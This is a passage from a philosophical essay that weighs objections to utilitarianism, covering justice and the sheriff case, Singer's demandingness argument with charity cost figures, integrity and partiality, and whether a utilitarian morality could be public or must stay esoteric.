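A utilitarian can agree that people are separate. Harsanyi's chooser knows that she will live only one of the lives, and Rawls allows that the theory can be reached without the spectator. Nearly every policy takes something from one person for another's benefit. Rawls's preference for 6, 6, 6 leaves two people 3 points worse off than they could be, for the sake of the third. The separateness of persons therefore can't rule out all balancing, but it does mean that a government owes the loser a better explanation than that the total went up. *Side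 constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) finds an "illicit slide" in Nozick's discussion between "to some extent" and "entirely". Rights may carry great weight without overriding every other consideration.

### Real cases have side effects

Utilitarians often begin their defence by disputing the facts. If surgeons killed visitors for their organs, people would stop going for check-ups. If the public discovered the sheriff's fraud, respect for the law would suffer, and Smart thought this could do more harm than hundreds of deaths. McCloskey answered by revising the case so that the sheriff has excellent evidence that nobody would find out. Smart conceded that a critic can always strengthen the story until a utilitarian has to side with the sheriff.

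Side effects matter more if a society uses utilitarianism openly. Citizens would know that officials were willing to frame people whenever they could hide it, so fear would spread even if no case was discovered. In a 1955 article that defended utilitarianism on this point, Rawls invented the word "telishment" for a system in which officials may convict innocent people for the general good. He thought a utilitarian justification for it was very unlikely.

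This is a good reason to reject the system, but it doesn't show that a single act by a sheriff whom nobody suspects is wrong. It is also a strange account of why killing the young man is wrong. The five lives saved outweigh his death, so the killing is wrong only once the anxiety of other patients is counted.

### Hare's two levels of thinking

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare gave a more systematic reply in an essay in Sen and Williams's collection. He distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At level 1, people act on fairly simple principles, which they have absorbed so deeply that they find breaking them repugnant. At level 2, they work out what is best for everyone affected, with unlimited time and full information.

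Ordinary people can't do level-2 thinking reliably, because they lack the facts and deceive themselves in their own favour. Hare therefore imagined an archangel who can, and who is an act utilitarian with human children to bring up. The archangel would give the children firm principles, probably including principles of justice, and teach them as much level-2 thinking as they could manage. They would need it when principles conflicted or a case was highly unusual, and above all when they chose which principles to teach the next generation.

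Hare thought that educators should weigh each case by how likely it is to happen when they choose which principles to teach. A story about perfect secrecy and certain rescue should then have almost no influence on their choice. People who have learned good principles will recoil from the surgeon, and Hare thought this was good. He accepted that a good person will occasionally do the wrong thing because she can't bring herself to break a principle.

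Hare dealt with cruel desires in a similar way. Rawls had objected that if people enjoy discriminating against others, a utilitarian must give that pleasure some weight. Hare agreed, but he expected the victim's suffering to exceed a sadist's pleasure in any case people were likely to meet. He added that sadists can often find other pleasures, and that indulging them has enormous side effects.

Hare's reply works best against the surgeon example, because the surgeon's situation is very strange. Ross's case is much closer to ordinary life, since people could often do slightly more good by breaking their word. Hare would tell them to keep it, because they will usually miscalculate. He also held that breaking a promise to a dying man harms him, even if he never finds out, because he wanted it kept. But Ross can increase the benefit of breaking the promise until it slightly outweighs that harm.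 Hare can warn people not to trust such a calculation, but he cannot say that the promise still binds someone who has calculated correctly.

### Rules that do the most good

In the same collection, Harsanyi argued for rule utilitarianism. He thought only this version could explain why a society does better when people have rights and obligations that may not be violated for mere expediency, except in extreme emergencies. On his view, the surgeon should ask which rule would do the most good if every surgeon followed it. A rule that allowed surgeons to kill visitors would keep people away from hospitals, so the surgeon must not kill the visitor even if nobody would find out.

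David Lyons argued in 1965 that rule utilitarianism collapses into act utilitarianism. If "never frame the innocent" has excellent results except when a secret frame-up would stop a massacre, then adding an exception for that case gives even better results. If the rule utilitarian adds every such exception, following the finished rule will mean doing exactly what an act utilitarian would do. Smart went further and suggested that the only rule that could cover every unforeseen case is "maximize probable benefit".

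Rule utilitarians can resist the collapse by pointing out that people have to learn the rules. A rule with hundreds of exceptions is hard to teach and easy to abuse, so the most beneficial code would be fairly simple. According to the introduction to Miller and Williams, Lyons himself read Mill as counting the burdens of enforcing a rule through punishment, disapproval and guilt. Hooker defends a theory of this general kind, with a code that everyone could know.

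But simple rules are open to Smart's charge of "rule worship". A rule utilitarian presumably favours rules because she cares about well-being, so why obey one when she knows that breaking it would do more good? Saying that universal obedience is better than universal disobedience doesn't answer this, since one person can break a rule while others keep it. She could reply that morality is a code people share rather than a goal each pursues alone. That view is reasonable, but it means that well-being is no longer her only reason for obeying.

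McCloskey thought rule utilitarianism would not prevent injustice either, because an unjust system of punishment might be more useful than a just one. For example, a law that imprisoned offenders' relatives might deter enough crime to raise total well-being. A rule utilitarian would then have to support the law unless she could find other harms that outweighed the gain.

### Accepting the verdict

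Smart accepted that if the sheriff's situation ever arose as McCloskey described it, the sheriff ought to frame the man. McCloskey had remarked that Smart was the only contemporary utilitarian he knew of who was "happy" with this conclusion. Smart protested that he was not happy about it and hoped the case would remain a mere logical possibility. He added that the alternative was also very hard to accept, since hundreds of people would die painfully.

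He also admitted that people would probably fear a man who could frame an innocent person, even when it was right, because someone tough enough to do that might also do terrible things for bad reasons. A utilitarian might therefore prefer to live among people too squeamish to act as the sheriff should.

Smart was unsure whether to trust the general principle or his feelings about the case, since childhood conditioning could explain both. Harsanyi was much more suspicious of moral intuitions. He noted that most people raised in slave-holding societies thought slavery was plainly justified. A theory that never clashed with ordinary opinion could not have shown that they were wrong. But many of those who defended slavery profited from it, whereas the belief that surgeons must not kill visitors does not so obviously serve one group at another's expense, although it may disadvantage patients who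 need organs.

The strangeness of these cases is a better defence of utilitarianism as a working standard than as a complete theory. A real sheriff almost never knows that one execution will stop a riot or that his secret is safe, so a society could reasonably ignore that possibility when it chooses its rules. But the complete theory is meant to cover every possible case, even the unlikely ones.

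### One violation to prevent five

In response, utilitarians raise an objection to deontology. Suppose five killers are each about to murder a different person, and the only way to stop them is to murder a sixth person. Deontologists usually say that murdering the sixth person would be wrong. But if violating a person's rights is so bad, one violation seems better than five. Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology.

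Nozick answered that a right limits what each person may do, and is not a goal for everyone to promote. The course notes for Pomona College's *Philosophy 33* apply this to the sheriff, who may not kill the innocent man but has no matching duty to prevent the rioters from killing. His duties therefore do not conflict, and his refusal would be irrational only if his goal were to minimise innocent deaths. This defends deontologists against the charge of contradiction, but it doesn't explain why anyone should accept the limit instead of the goal.

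Foot's partial explanation was that refraining from injuring people is a stricter duty than preventing others from injuring them. Without that difference, a tyrant could make it someone's duty to torture one prisoner by threatening to torture five otherwise. A utilitarian can reply that giving in encourages more threats, but this is another side effect, and it would not apply to a tyrant making his last threat.

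Foot's point does not cover cases in which the same person is responsible for all the deaths. Thomson imagined that the surgeon had poisoned his five patients, hoping to inherit from them, and now repents. If he does nothing, he will have murdered five people, but if he kills the young man for his organs, he will have killed only one. Thomson thought he still must not operate. A duty to minimize one's own killings would require him to operate, so the reason he must not probably has to do with the young man.

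One suggestion comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that nobody should treat a person merely as a means. The surgeon needs the young man's body, whereas the bystander at the switch could save the five even if the workman on the other track were not there. But Thomson also described a track that loops back towards the five, so that they survive only if the trolley hits a heavy man on the way. Here the bystander does need the man, but Thomson thought it was permissible to turn the trolley anyway.

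Frances Kamm and Thomas Nagel give what is probably the best answer. If people were allowed to kill someone whenever this prevented more killings, nobody would have the status of a person whom others may not sacrifice. The five victims are terribly wronged, but they and everyone else keep that status. A utilitarian may reply that the status is a poor consolation if respecting it leaves more people dead, and that being worth saving is a kind of status too. With this answer, deontologists explain what they value, but they do not show that a utilitarian must value it.

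### Small risks of serious harm

Strict prohibitions are also hard to defend when harm is uncertain. Suppose 10 million people take a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives but kills one healthy recipient in a million. About ten people will die from it, and the chance that nobody does is roughly one in 22,000. A rule against doing anything that might kill an innocent person would forbid giving the vaccine, and would also forbid driving a car.

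A deontologist could instead permit risks below some limit, such as one in 100,000. Each injection would then be permissible, but the programme as a whole would be almost certain to kill someone. Whether the programme broke the rule would depend on whether it counted as one act or 10 million. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised a problem of this kind in 2006.

Another option is to prohibit only intended killing, which would permit the vaccine because nobody intends the deaths it causes. In Foot's counterexample, a hospital can save five patients by making a gas, but the process will release lethal fumes into the room of a patient who can't be moved. The doctors don't intend his death, yet Foot thought making the gas would be wrong. A deontologist can say that the vaccine is different because it improves each recipient's own chances and people can refuse it. This is a good answer for vaccines,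 but not for traffic fumes, which people can't refuse and which may harm some of them for other people's benefit.

Courts have a similar problem. If judges convict 1,000 defendants who are each 99 per cent likely to be guilty, they should expect to punish about ten innocent people. Deontologists can reasonably distinguish convicting an innocent person by mistake from framing one deliberately, but they still have to decide how likely guilt must be before a court may convict.

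Most of these difficulties apply to absolute prohibitions, which Ross and Foot did not defend. Ross observed that almost any act, even a right one, will probably harm some innocent person slightly, and wanted people to weigh the duties on each side. Foot left open whether a large enough benefit could justify killing someone. Smart doubted that anyone could weigh a serious injustice against hundreds of painful deaths, and Ross admitted that he had no general rule for comparing duties. A thoughtful person may manage without such a rule, but a regulator who approves one vaccine and rejects another has to tell the public how much risk is acceptable.

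## Does it ask too much of individuals?

Most people would say a surgeon does nothing wrong if he spends his bonus on a boat while children die because they lack mosquito nets. An act utilitarian has to disagree, since the money could have done far more good, and has to say that nearly everyone in a rich country does wrong in the same way.

### From a drowning child to a large donation

In November 1971, nine million refugees from East Bengal were short of food, shelter and medicine. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, argued that people in rich countries were wrong not to help them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

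1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If a person can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering by giving up things that matter much less.
4. So they ought to give, and it is wrong not to.

Singer expected few people to dispute the first premise. To support the second, he imagined walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. He said he ought to wade in and save the child, because muddy clothes are trivial compared with a death.

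The refugees were thousands of miles away, but Singer thought distance mattered only if it made help less effective, and relief workers on the spot had largely solved that problem. He also thought that people were not excused because millions of others could help, just as nobody may leave the child in the pond because other bystanders are doing nothing. He pointed out that even if £5 from everyone would be enough, we can conclude that nobody owes more than that only if everyone else actually gives £5.

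The third premise is factual. Some critics thought that, until population growth slowed, famine relief only postponed starvation. Singer replied that they should pay for whatever would work better.

The second premise is Singer's strong principle. It requires people to give until they reach "marginal utility", where giving more would cause them and their dependants as much suffering as it would relieve. His moderate principle requires them to prevent something very bad only when they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. It would let a father keep his children in decent housing, but probably not buy a new coat because his old one is out of fashion. Singer thought the strong principle was correct and offered the moderate one to show that even this would transform people's lives. He later conceded that the moderate principle made the duty too easy to avoid, since someone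 could insist, without being obviously irrational, that dressing fashionably is morally significant.

Neither of Singer's principles assumes utilitarianism. He counted doing something "wrong in itself" as one kind of sacrifice, so a deontologist who would never steal to feed refugees can accept both. Utilitarianism also requires people to increase happiness where there is no suffering to prevent.

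### Where the giving would stop

GiveWell, an American organisation that researches how much good charities do, estimates what it costs to save a life. Its *Our Top Charities* puts the figure at $5,500 for mosquito nets from the Against Malaria Foundation, averaged over grants made in 2022–2024. A nurse who has $55,000 a year after tax could expect to save one life a year by giving the foundation a tenth of it.

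Finding where the strong principle would let the nurse stop means measuring her losses on the same scale as the gains. Suppose that living for a year on half as much money lowers her well-being as much as losing a year of life would, and that each further halving lowers it by the same amount again. This probably overstates her loss by a lot, so it favours the nurse. Suppose also that each child she saves gains 50 years of life.

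| She lives on | Extra gift | Lives saved | Years of life gained | Her extra loss, in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $27,500 | $27,500 | 5 | 250 | 1 |
| $13,750 | $13,750 | 2.5 | 125 | 1 |
| $6,875 | $6,875 | 1.25 | 62.5 | 1 |
| … | … | … | … | 1 |
| $215 | $215 | 0.04 | 2 | 1 |
| $107 | $107 | 0.02 | just under 1 | 1 |

On these assumptions, she should keep giving until she lives on about $215 a year. Nobody could keep a nursing job on that, so in practice she should keep what she needs to stay healthy and employed. If that is $20,000 a year, she should give away $35,000, which saves about six lives a year, and she should also give away any pay rise. The moderate principle would require her to give much less. If she spends $5,500 a year on things she admits are trivial, she would have to give that amount.

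GiveWell (2017) warns that such estimates rest on limited information and are often "extremely rough". But even if saving a life cost ten times as much, by the same calculation she should give until she was living on about $1,700. Singer acknowledged that other people's gifts matter too, because a donor who knows that others have met a need no longer has to meet it. In November 2026, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving and the foundation Good Ventures committed another $3.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). If large donors pay for the cheapest programmes, the next life will cost more to save, but they are a long way from paying for everything. GiveWell (2026) estimates that the grants it directed in its 2025 financial year will save 86,000 lives, while more than four million young children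 die every year in low- and middle-income countries, mostly from preventable causes.

Kagan (1982) objects that consequentialism sets no limit to the sacrifices morality can require, whereas ordinary morality lets people promote the good without requiring it. This difference is hard to see in the pond case because the rescue happens only once. The nurse faces the same choice every time she is paid, and someone who would gladly ruin one suit to save a child may deny that she has to keep making such sacrifices all her life. Singer replied that this counts against ordinary standards, not against his argument.

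### Other people's children

Suppose the nurse has saved $5,500 for her daughter's violin lessons. Under the strong principle, she should buy nets instead, because her daughter's pleasure in the violin is worth less than another child's life. The principle also requires her to save two strangers' children from a fire rather than her own, unless the side effects of doing so would be worse than a death.

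A utilitarian can justify much ordinary favouritism. Parents know their own children's needs, and children do better with adults who are devoted to them. Singer agreed that it may normally be best for people to look after their own lives first, but he thought that mass starvation overrode this rule.

Critics reply that this is the wrong kind of reason. The mother pays for the lessons because the girl is her daughter, not because parental devotion is good for society. If devotion were simply one more good to promote, she should neglect her own daughter whenever this would lead two other parents to look after theirs. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man who can rescue only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Williams said that if the man has to work out that morality allows him to choose her, he has had "one thought too many".

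### George and Jim

In his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, Williams presents two cases about a person's work and convictions. In one, George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, could have a job developing chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he turns it down, it will go to a man who will pursue the research with much more enthusiasm. A utilitarian would tell George to take the job.

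Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers, chosen at random, as a warning to protesters. The captain offers Jim, as an honoured guest, the chance to shoot one of them. If he does, the other nineteen will go free, but if he refuses, a man named Pedro will kill all twenty. The villagers beg Jim to accept, and a utilitarian would tell him to.

Williams thought the utilitarian answer was probably right for Jim but wrong for George. His deeper complaint was about how utilitarians reach these answers. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2019) separates two charges. The first is that utilitarians hold people responsible for too much, including what others do, so that if Jim refuses, he must answer for deaths that Pedro causes. The second is that thinking like a utilitarian destroys a person's integrity. George has built his life partly around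 his opposition to these weapons. In a passage quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics*, Williams calls it absurd to demand that such a man "step aside from his own project and decision" when the sums favor a different choice, especially as they depend partly on other people's projects.

The villagers have projects too, and nineteen more of them would die if Jim refused. The MIT notes suggest that a consequentialist could call Jim's refusal as wrong as Pedro's killing but blame Jim less, since his motives are better. Sobel observes in *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection* that appeals to integrity persuade people only when the project merely gets in the way of helping. Nobody thinks a man may hurt others because his life's ambition depends on it. This is a fair point against a painter who will not give up painting to do relief work, but George is refusing to help make weapons,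 so his case depends partly on the distinction between doing harm and allowing it, which deontologists accept and utilitarians reject.

### Juan's trip to see his wife

Railton's *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984) applies the distinction between a criterion and a decision procedure to love. He describes two devoted husbands. John says he looks after Anne because people should help where they are well placed to, and he knows her needs best. Anne might well feel hurt by this. Juan says he loves Linda and that doing things for her is almost part of him. When a friend asks about needier people he could help, Juan answers that nobody could have a marriage like theirs if everyone kept asking who needed them most. He adds that the world is better for such marriages.

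Railton calls someone like Juan a sophisticated consequentialist. Juan wants to lead the life that does the most good, but he doesn't think about total good when he buys Linda a present. He would change his life if he came to think it morally indefensible.

Railton tests this with a case in which love conflicts with doing the most good. Juan and Linda live in different cities and meet every other week. One week Linda sounds low, so Juan makes an extra trip, although he knows the fare would do more good if he sent it to Oxfam for a village well. On Railton's view, the trip is wrong. But Juan may do more good over his life by being the kind of man who goes, if a man capable of staying at home would be less devoted to Linda and would become more cynical and self-centred.

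Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, think that Railton misplaces the problem, which lies in the conditions that govern the relationship as well as in what the agent thinks about from day to day. Railton had pointed out that ordinary affection is conditional too, since people drift apart or move away, but it matters what the condition is. Linda could accept that Juan would leave if she became cruel, but she might find it much harder to accept that he would leave if he could do more good as a single man.

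Railton's argument defends Juan's commitment to his marriage, but it doesn't excuse spending on things that neither he nor Linda would miss. Railton accepts that the standard is demanding, but says how demanding depends on the state of the world. If the government runs a good disaster service, private citizens have little reason to abandon their own plans to help after a flood. He therefore expects consequentialists to put much of their effort into improving institutions. Better institutions would reduce the demands on a future nurse, but the present nurse still has to decide what to do with her salary.

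### Extra weight for oneself

Samuel Scheffler proposed a more direct remedy in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). Under his proposal, people may multiply the weight of their own interests by some number and act on the new total. They may still do what is best overall, but they don't have to. According to Bennett (1989), in *Two Departures from Consequentialism*, this permission covers whatever a person naturally cares about, so the nurse could give extra weight to her daughter's interests as well as her own.

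The multiplier has to be very large to make much difference. If the nurse counts a year of her own well-being as worth ten years of a stranger's, she can stop at about $1,700 instead of $215, according to the figures in the table. To keep half her salary, she needs a multiplier above 125.

Kagan objected that the permission would also excuse harming people. Suppose the nurse uses a multiplier of 126, and someone is about to take half of her remaining $27,500. Her loss of one year would count as 126, while a stranger's remaining 50 years would still count as 50, so she could kill the stranger if that were the only way to keep her money. Scheffler can avoid this result by adding a rule against doing harm, but then he must defend that rule separately, and it was already the main point in dispute between utilitarians and deontologists.

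### Too demanding for whom?

Sobel asks why people count only the helper's losses when they judge whether a morality demands too much. Joe has two healthy kidneys and could live a decent but reduced life with one. Sally will die unless she gets one of them. Most people think that morality would ask too much of Joe if it required him to donate. But a morality that lets him refuse allows Sally to die, which is a much greater loss than his would be. By that measure, ordinary morality is more demanding than one that requires Joe to donate.

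The critic will say that the cases differ because morality would *require* Joe's loss and only *permit* Sally's. Sobel replies that anyone who says this has already rejected consequentialism, on which a loss is equally bad either way. The complaint about demands therefore cannot be the reason for rejecting consequentialism. A deontologist might argue instead that Joe's kidney belongs to him, but she would have to defend that claim separately.

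I find no way around this if the objection is only about the size of the burden.

 

Joe and Sally also differ in a practical way under a public standard, because only Joe has to act on it. If he and most others ignore a rule that requires donation, the rule does not help Sally.

### Better and worse without a line

Scalar utilitarians, such as the philosopher Alastair Norcross, rank acts as morally better or worse and do not call any of them a duty. It is better for the nurse to give $5,500 than nothing, and better still to give $11,000, but no amount is required. This avoids an oddity in the usual version of act utilitarianism, which says that a woman acts wrongly if she saves six lives when she could have saved seven, just as she does if she saves none. A scalar utilitarian says that saving six is far better than saving none and a little worse than saving seven.

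The nurse no longer fails in a duty when she pays for violin lessons, but paying for the nets still ranks higher every time. Anyone who found the old verdict oppressive because she could never put her daughter first under it may not find the new one much better.

The scalar view works well as a public standard for some purposes. A minister choosing between two budgets needs only a ranking. But people also use moral standards to tell one another what they may demand and what they may blame someone for. Suppose one woman spends $5,500 on a holiday when donating it would have saved a life, and another kills a stranger for the same sum. Ignoring side effects such as fear and grief, each choice results in one more death than the alternative. The scalar view ranks the two choices about equally and doesn't classify either as wrong.

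A scalar utilitarian can reply that blame and punishment are also acts to be judged by their results. Punishing murderers prevents murders, whereas punishing everyone who takes a holiday would cause misery and probably save few lives. This reply gives a sensible answer in the ordinary case, but it makes blame depend on what blaming achieves, and the sheriff who framed an innocent man could have defended the punishment in the same way.

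Society would then have to draw its own line between duty and generosity, with results as a guide. Sidgwick and the philosopher J. O. Urmson worried that if a moral code asks too much, people will stop obeying even its basic rules. Singer thought a general breakdown unlikely, and noted that what people are willing to do depends heavily on what those around them do and expect. A call to give half sounds absurd where a rich man who gives 5 per cent counts as very generous. A society could begin by expecting 10 per cent and raise the figure as people got used to it. A scalar utilitarian could support this much as she supports a speed limit, but she could not tell someone who gave 9 per cent that he had done wrong, only that 10 would have been better.

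## Could everyone know and accept it without defeating its purpose?

A utilitarian who thinks people should give away most of their income may do more good by asking them for a tenth. She then judges by one standard and recommends another. This could happen well beyond charity if people who all tried to produce the greatest happiness produced less happiness than people who followed ordinary moral rules.

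In *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, Eggleston (2013) calls act utilitarianism self-defeating if a society that believed in it would be less happy than one that believed in some other morality. The paper collects the usual reasons for expecting this. People would spend too long calculating, and they would often get the answer wrong because they can't predict the effects of their acts. They would also cheat in their own favour. For example, a man might fudge his tax return to buy a huge television and tell himself that he is stimulating the economy. People would also lose forms of friendship and cooperation that depend on treating honesty or a promise as a reason in itself.

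People can try to do what is most useful and fail, just as people who try hard to fall asleep often stay awake. Bentham thought it was self-contradictory to call the attempt dangerous, but it would only be contradictory to say that the most useful act itself is not useful.

Utilitarians can deal with some of these problems by following simple rules instead of calculating. Loss of trust is harder to fix, because it depends on what other people know about utilitarians.

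### Promises between known utilitarians

In *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967), D. H. Hodgson argued that promising and truth-telling would break down in a group whose members were all perfectly rational act utilitarians and all knew it. *Utility, Publicity and Manipulation* (Piper 1978) defends a version of this argument. Suppose that two members of such a group, Maria and Tom, agree to play tennis on Saturday.

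1. The agreement gives Maria a new reason to go only if it makes going more useful than it would have been anyway.
2. It makes going more useful only if Tom now expects her more than he did before.
3. Tom is rational, so he expects her more only if he thinks that the agreement has given her a new reason to go.
4. Maria's reason therefore depends on Tom's expectation, which depends on Maria's reason, and the agreement changes nothing.

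Suppose Maria and Tom would get 10 units of well-being from going to a game together, 6 from both staying at home, and none if only one of them went. If Maria thinks Tom will go with probability *p*, going is worth 10*p* and staying at home is worth 6(1 − *p*), so she should go if *p* is above 0.375. In ordinary life the agreement raises *p* close to 1, but if Hodgson is right, it would leave *p* unchanged.

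The tennis game comes from Gibbard's 1971 dissertation, which replied to Hodgson. If Maria and Tom both know that people in their society have kept such agreements in the past, each has evidence that the other will come. Gibbard added that people in a society newly converted to act utilitarianism would sometimes keep an agreement in order to teach others what to expect. The philosopher David Lewis gave a similar reply in 1972. He imagined two utilitarians in separate rooms who do well only if they press the same button, red or green. Lewis thought that each can believe the other's message if both are truthful whenever it is best for the other to have true beliefs, and that nothing in act utilitarianism prevents them from being truthful in this way.

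Piper answers that these replies assume the trust they are meant to explain. If nobody has ever had a reason to rely on a promise, there is no history to consult. Tom could not even assume that Maria will choose between the court and her home, since she might just as well walk the dog or do a headstand. This may be true of utilitarians who start from nothing, but no real society would start that way. People who adopted the theory tomorrow would remember a lifetime of kept promises, and would reasonably expect most promises to still be kept.

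This reply still leaves a milder worry. Piper points out that benevolence can be a motive for lying or breaking a promise. If Tom promises to lend Maria his car for a job interview, she can count on it only until he finds someone who needs the car slightly more. He will weigh her disappointment and lost confidence before letting her down, which makes him fairly dependable. But Maria could rely more on someone who thinks his promise settles the matter.

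### Sidgwick's secret exceptions

Sidgwick thought that a community of "enlightened Utilitarians" could openly use complicated rules with many exceptions. But he thought that in the society of his day, announcing an exception might weaken a good rule and do more harm than the exception did good.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains this with two of his examples. It would be a disaster if everyone lied or everyone stayed celibate. Society can safely tell people that they may stay celibate, because most will want to marry anyway, but the general dislike of lying would fade once everyone knew that lying was allowed.

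Sidgwick concluded that it may be right to do something in secret that would be wrong in public, and that a utilitarian may have to give different people different advice. De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend him in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), where they divide his conclusion into four parts and give an example of each.

| What may be right, according to Sidgwick | Example from de Lazari-Radek and Singer |
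|---|---|
| Doing and privately recommending what one should not advocate openly | Urging the public to give 10 per cent, while giving far more and telling a committed friend to do the same |
| Teaching one group what it would be wrong to teach another | Training a few chosen officers to break terrorists psychologically, while ordering the rest to treat all prisoners humanely |
| Doing in secret what would be wrong in public | A general spares a deserter who has two small children, and has the records destroyed |
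| Doing what one should not recommend even in private | A surgeon kills a patient to save four others, certain that nobody will ever know |

They think the surgeon in this story acts rightly. They also think that real doctors never have such certainty, and that it is probably best to tell them, in private as well as in public, never to consider doing the same.

Sidgwick admitted that "the moral consciousness of a plain man broadly repudiates" an esoteric morality, meaning one that differs from the morality people teach openly. He thought that utilitarians had good reason to encourage this rejection, and to keep the case for secrecy fairly secret too. The legal philosopher David Luban calls this "conspiratorial utilitarianism", though Sidgwick set it out in a book that anyone could buy.

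The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a more extreme possibility in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A theory is self-effacing if it requires everyone to believe some other theory, so that not even an enlightened few still know the truth. For example, artists who care about their work for its own sake may bring about more happiness than artists who paint to increase happiness. If all of life were like this, utilitarians would do the most good by forgetting their theory. Parfit did not think this would make the theory false. He distinguished the theory people morally ought to try to believe from the theory that is best justified.

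Bernard Williams argued that if utilitarianism is true, it is probably better that people not believe it, and if it is false, it is certainly better that they not believe it. Eggleston replies that "better" changes meaning between the two cases, since disbelief makes people happier in the first and more accurate in the second. This is a good defence of the theory's truth, but a society choosing a public standard would have reason to reject utilitarianism even if only the first half of Williams's argument were correct.

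### Government House

Williams also had a moral objection, which he and Sen summed up in the name "Government House utilitarianism", after the usual name for a British colonial governor's residence. In this analogy, the governor understands the theory, and the people he governs follow whatever simpler rules he thinks are good for them.

Parents treat small children in much the same way, hiding some of their reasons and arranging what the children see and hear. Piper accepts this because the children will grow up and can then judge what their parents did. She thinks a secretive utilitarian can't expect the public ever to reach that point. Sidgwick could have answered that secrecy would end when the public became enlightened, but if Piper is right about Hodgson's argument, even a society of enlightened utilitarians would need secrecy.

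Republican political philosophers, who define freedom as not being under anyone's arbitrary power, have a related complaint. They consider a slave with a kind master unfree, because nothing forces the master to be kind. Eggleston replies that Philip Pettit, a leading republican, wants governments to reduce domination overall and would tolerate a little of it to do so, and that he could therefore accept a secret morality if it served people's common interests. That is true, but Pettit also says that power is arbitrary unless something forces its holders to serve those interests. It is hard to see what would force an elite to do so if nobody else knew what standard it was using.

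Utilitarians have their own reason to worry about secrecy, because nobody can correct the mistakes of people who apply the theory in secret. Restricting the theory to an enlightened few is supposed to stop ordinary people from applying it badly and in their own favour, but clever people do this too. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that consequentialists have strong reasons to favour openness in most situations.

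*Government House Moral Theory* (2021), a chapter in *Secret Government*, looks for a stricter rule in Williams's work, one that would forbid officials from ever hiding the moral theory behind a policy. Under this rule, a utilitarian could not defend her plans in the language of rights. The chapter finds no argument in Williams that establishes the rule, and concludes that it "lacks compelling justification". This conclusion applies only to a ban without exceptions, so a person can accept it and still think that officials should nearly always give their real reasons.

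### Eggleston's three versions of the publicity condition

Many philosophers have treated openness as a test that any moral theory must pass. Eggleston distinguishes three versions of this publicity condition, each stricter than the one before:

- **No self-effacing theories.** A theory is unacceptable if there could be circumstances in which it required everyone not to believe it.
- **No esoteric theories.** A theory is unacceptable if there could be circumstances in which it required anyone not to believe it.
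- **Rawls's condition.** People must be able to accept the theory and acknowledge it openly to one another. Rawls imagined people choosing principles on the understanding that everyone would know them, as if they had all agreed to them together. He thought that this shared knowledge should make their society more stable.

A theory passes the second version of the test but fails Rawls's if everyone may believe it but acknowledging it openly would cause chaos. Piper describes a society in which everyone is an act utilitarian but nobody talks about it, and each person assumes the others follow ordinary moral rules. Rawls did not use his condition to dismiss utilitarianism, and Eggleston notes that Rawls seems to have thought the theory could meet it.

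Eggleston gives two arguments that even the weakest version of the condition is unreasonable. The first is that it begs the question. People can't choose their beliefs the way they choose whether to steal a bicycle, so a theory can require people to disbelieve it only by requiring acts that lead to disbelief, such as setting up schools that teach something else. The condition therefore rules out certain acts whatever their results, but consequentialists and their critics disagree about precisely whether results should decide such matters.

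This argument works well against Kurt Baier, who called "esoteric morality" a contradiction in terms. It works less well against someone who argues for openness on moral grounds, and Eggleston allows such arguments as part of a rival theory. A follower of Kant, for example, might say that a principle is justified only if one could defend it to each person face to face, which nobody can do while hiding it from them. The first refutation shows that anyone who holds such a view has to defend it, as utilitarians have to defend theirs.

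The second refutation is that almost every moral theory fails the test. If a theory requires people to prevent a disaster when they can do so with little sacrifice, it requires this even when the only way to prevent the disaster would make everyone stop believing the theory. The theory is therefore self-effacing. Kant's theory has the same problem if the only alternative to telling a lie would make everyone stop believing Kant. The only theories that pass are those that treat people's continued belief in them as more important than everything else, including the lives of innocent people, and Eggleston reasonably thinks that no sensible theory would do that.

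The logic is sound, but it depends on situations that Eggleston admits are unlikely ever to arise. The usual complaint against act utilitarianism is about ordinary life, where people are biased and need to trust one another. Eggleston grants that a version of the publicity condition about the actual world might be useful and would need separate discussion. He also quotes the philosopher David Brink, who thinks a theory is less plausible if it violates publicity in the actual world. A society deciding what to teach and use would need the actual-world version, which neither refutation addresses.

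Cholbi (2021), in *What's wrong with esoteric morality*, tries to argue for openness without assuming that secrecy is wrong. Every moral theory requires some people to bear burdens, and people who bear a burden, such as the pains of childbirth or the loss of a home, know things about it that nobody else does. He concludes that nobody can justify the burdens without consulting those who bear them. Because the parts of a theory support one another, he thinks the whole theory must be open to their scrutiny.

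A utilitarian should welcome the first half of Cholbi's argument, since she can't add up well-being without knowing how people's lives are going. But she could ask people how much a burden hurts without telling them why she wants to know. The argument also depends on the claim that people's willingness to accept a burden is evidence that it is justified. A utilitarian may reply that it is mostly evidence of how much the burden hurts them.

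### Right acts that people should punish

Hooker judges acts by an ideal moral code, as rule utilitarians do. He held in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000) that the deception Sidgwick allowed would be wrong even if it maximised the good. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that Hooker's code includes a rule about preventing disasters, and that this rule can require the same deception.

They imagine a country whose soldiers panic so easily that it can defend itself only by teaching them never to leave their posts without orders. One soldier is a genius who can tell when resistance is useless. When the enemy attacks, he sees that his platoon will die for nothing, and he runs. A television crew asks him why he didn't stay. If he says that the rule has an exception for disasters, other soldiers will see disasters everywhere and the country will fall, so he has to lie. Hooker can reply that such cases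 are rare, but his theory still doesn't exclude secrecy altogether.

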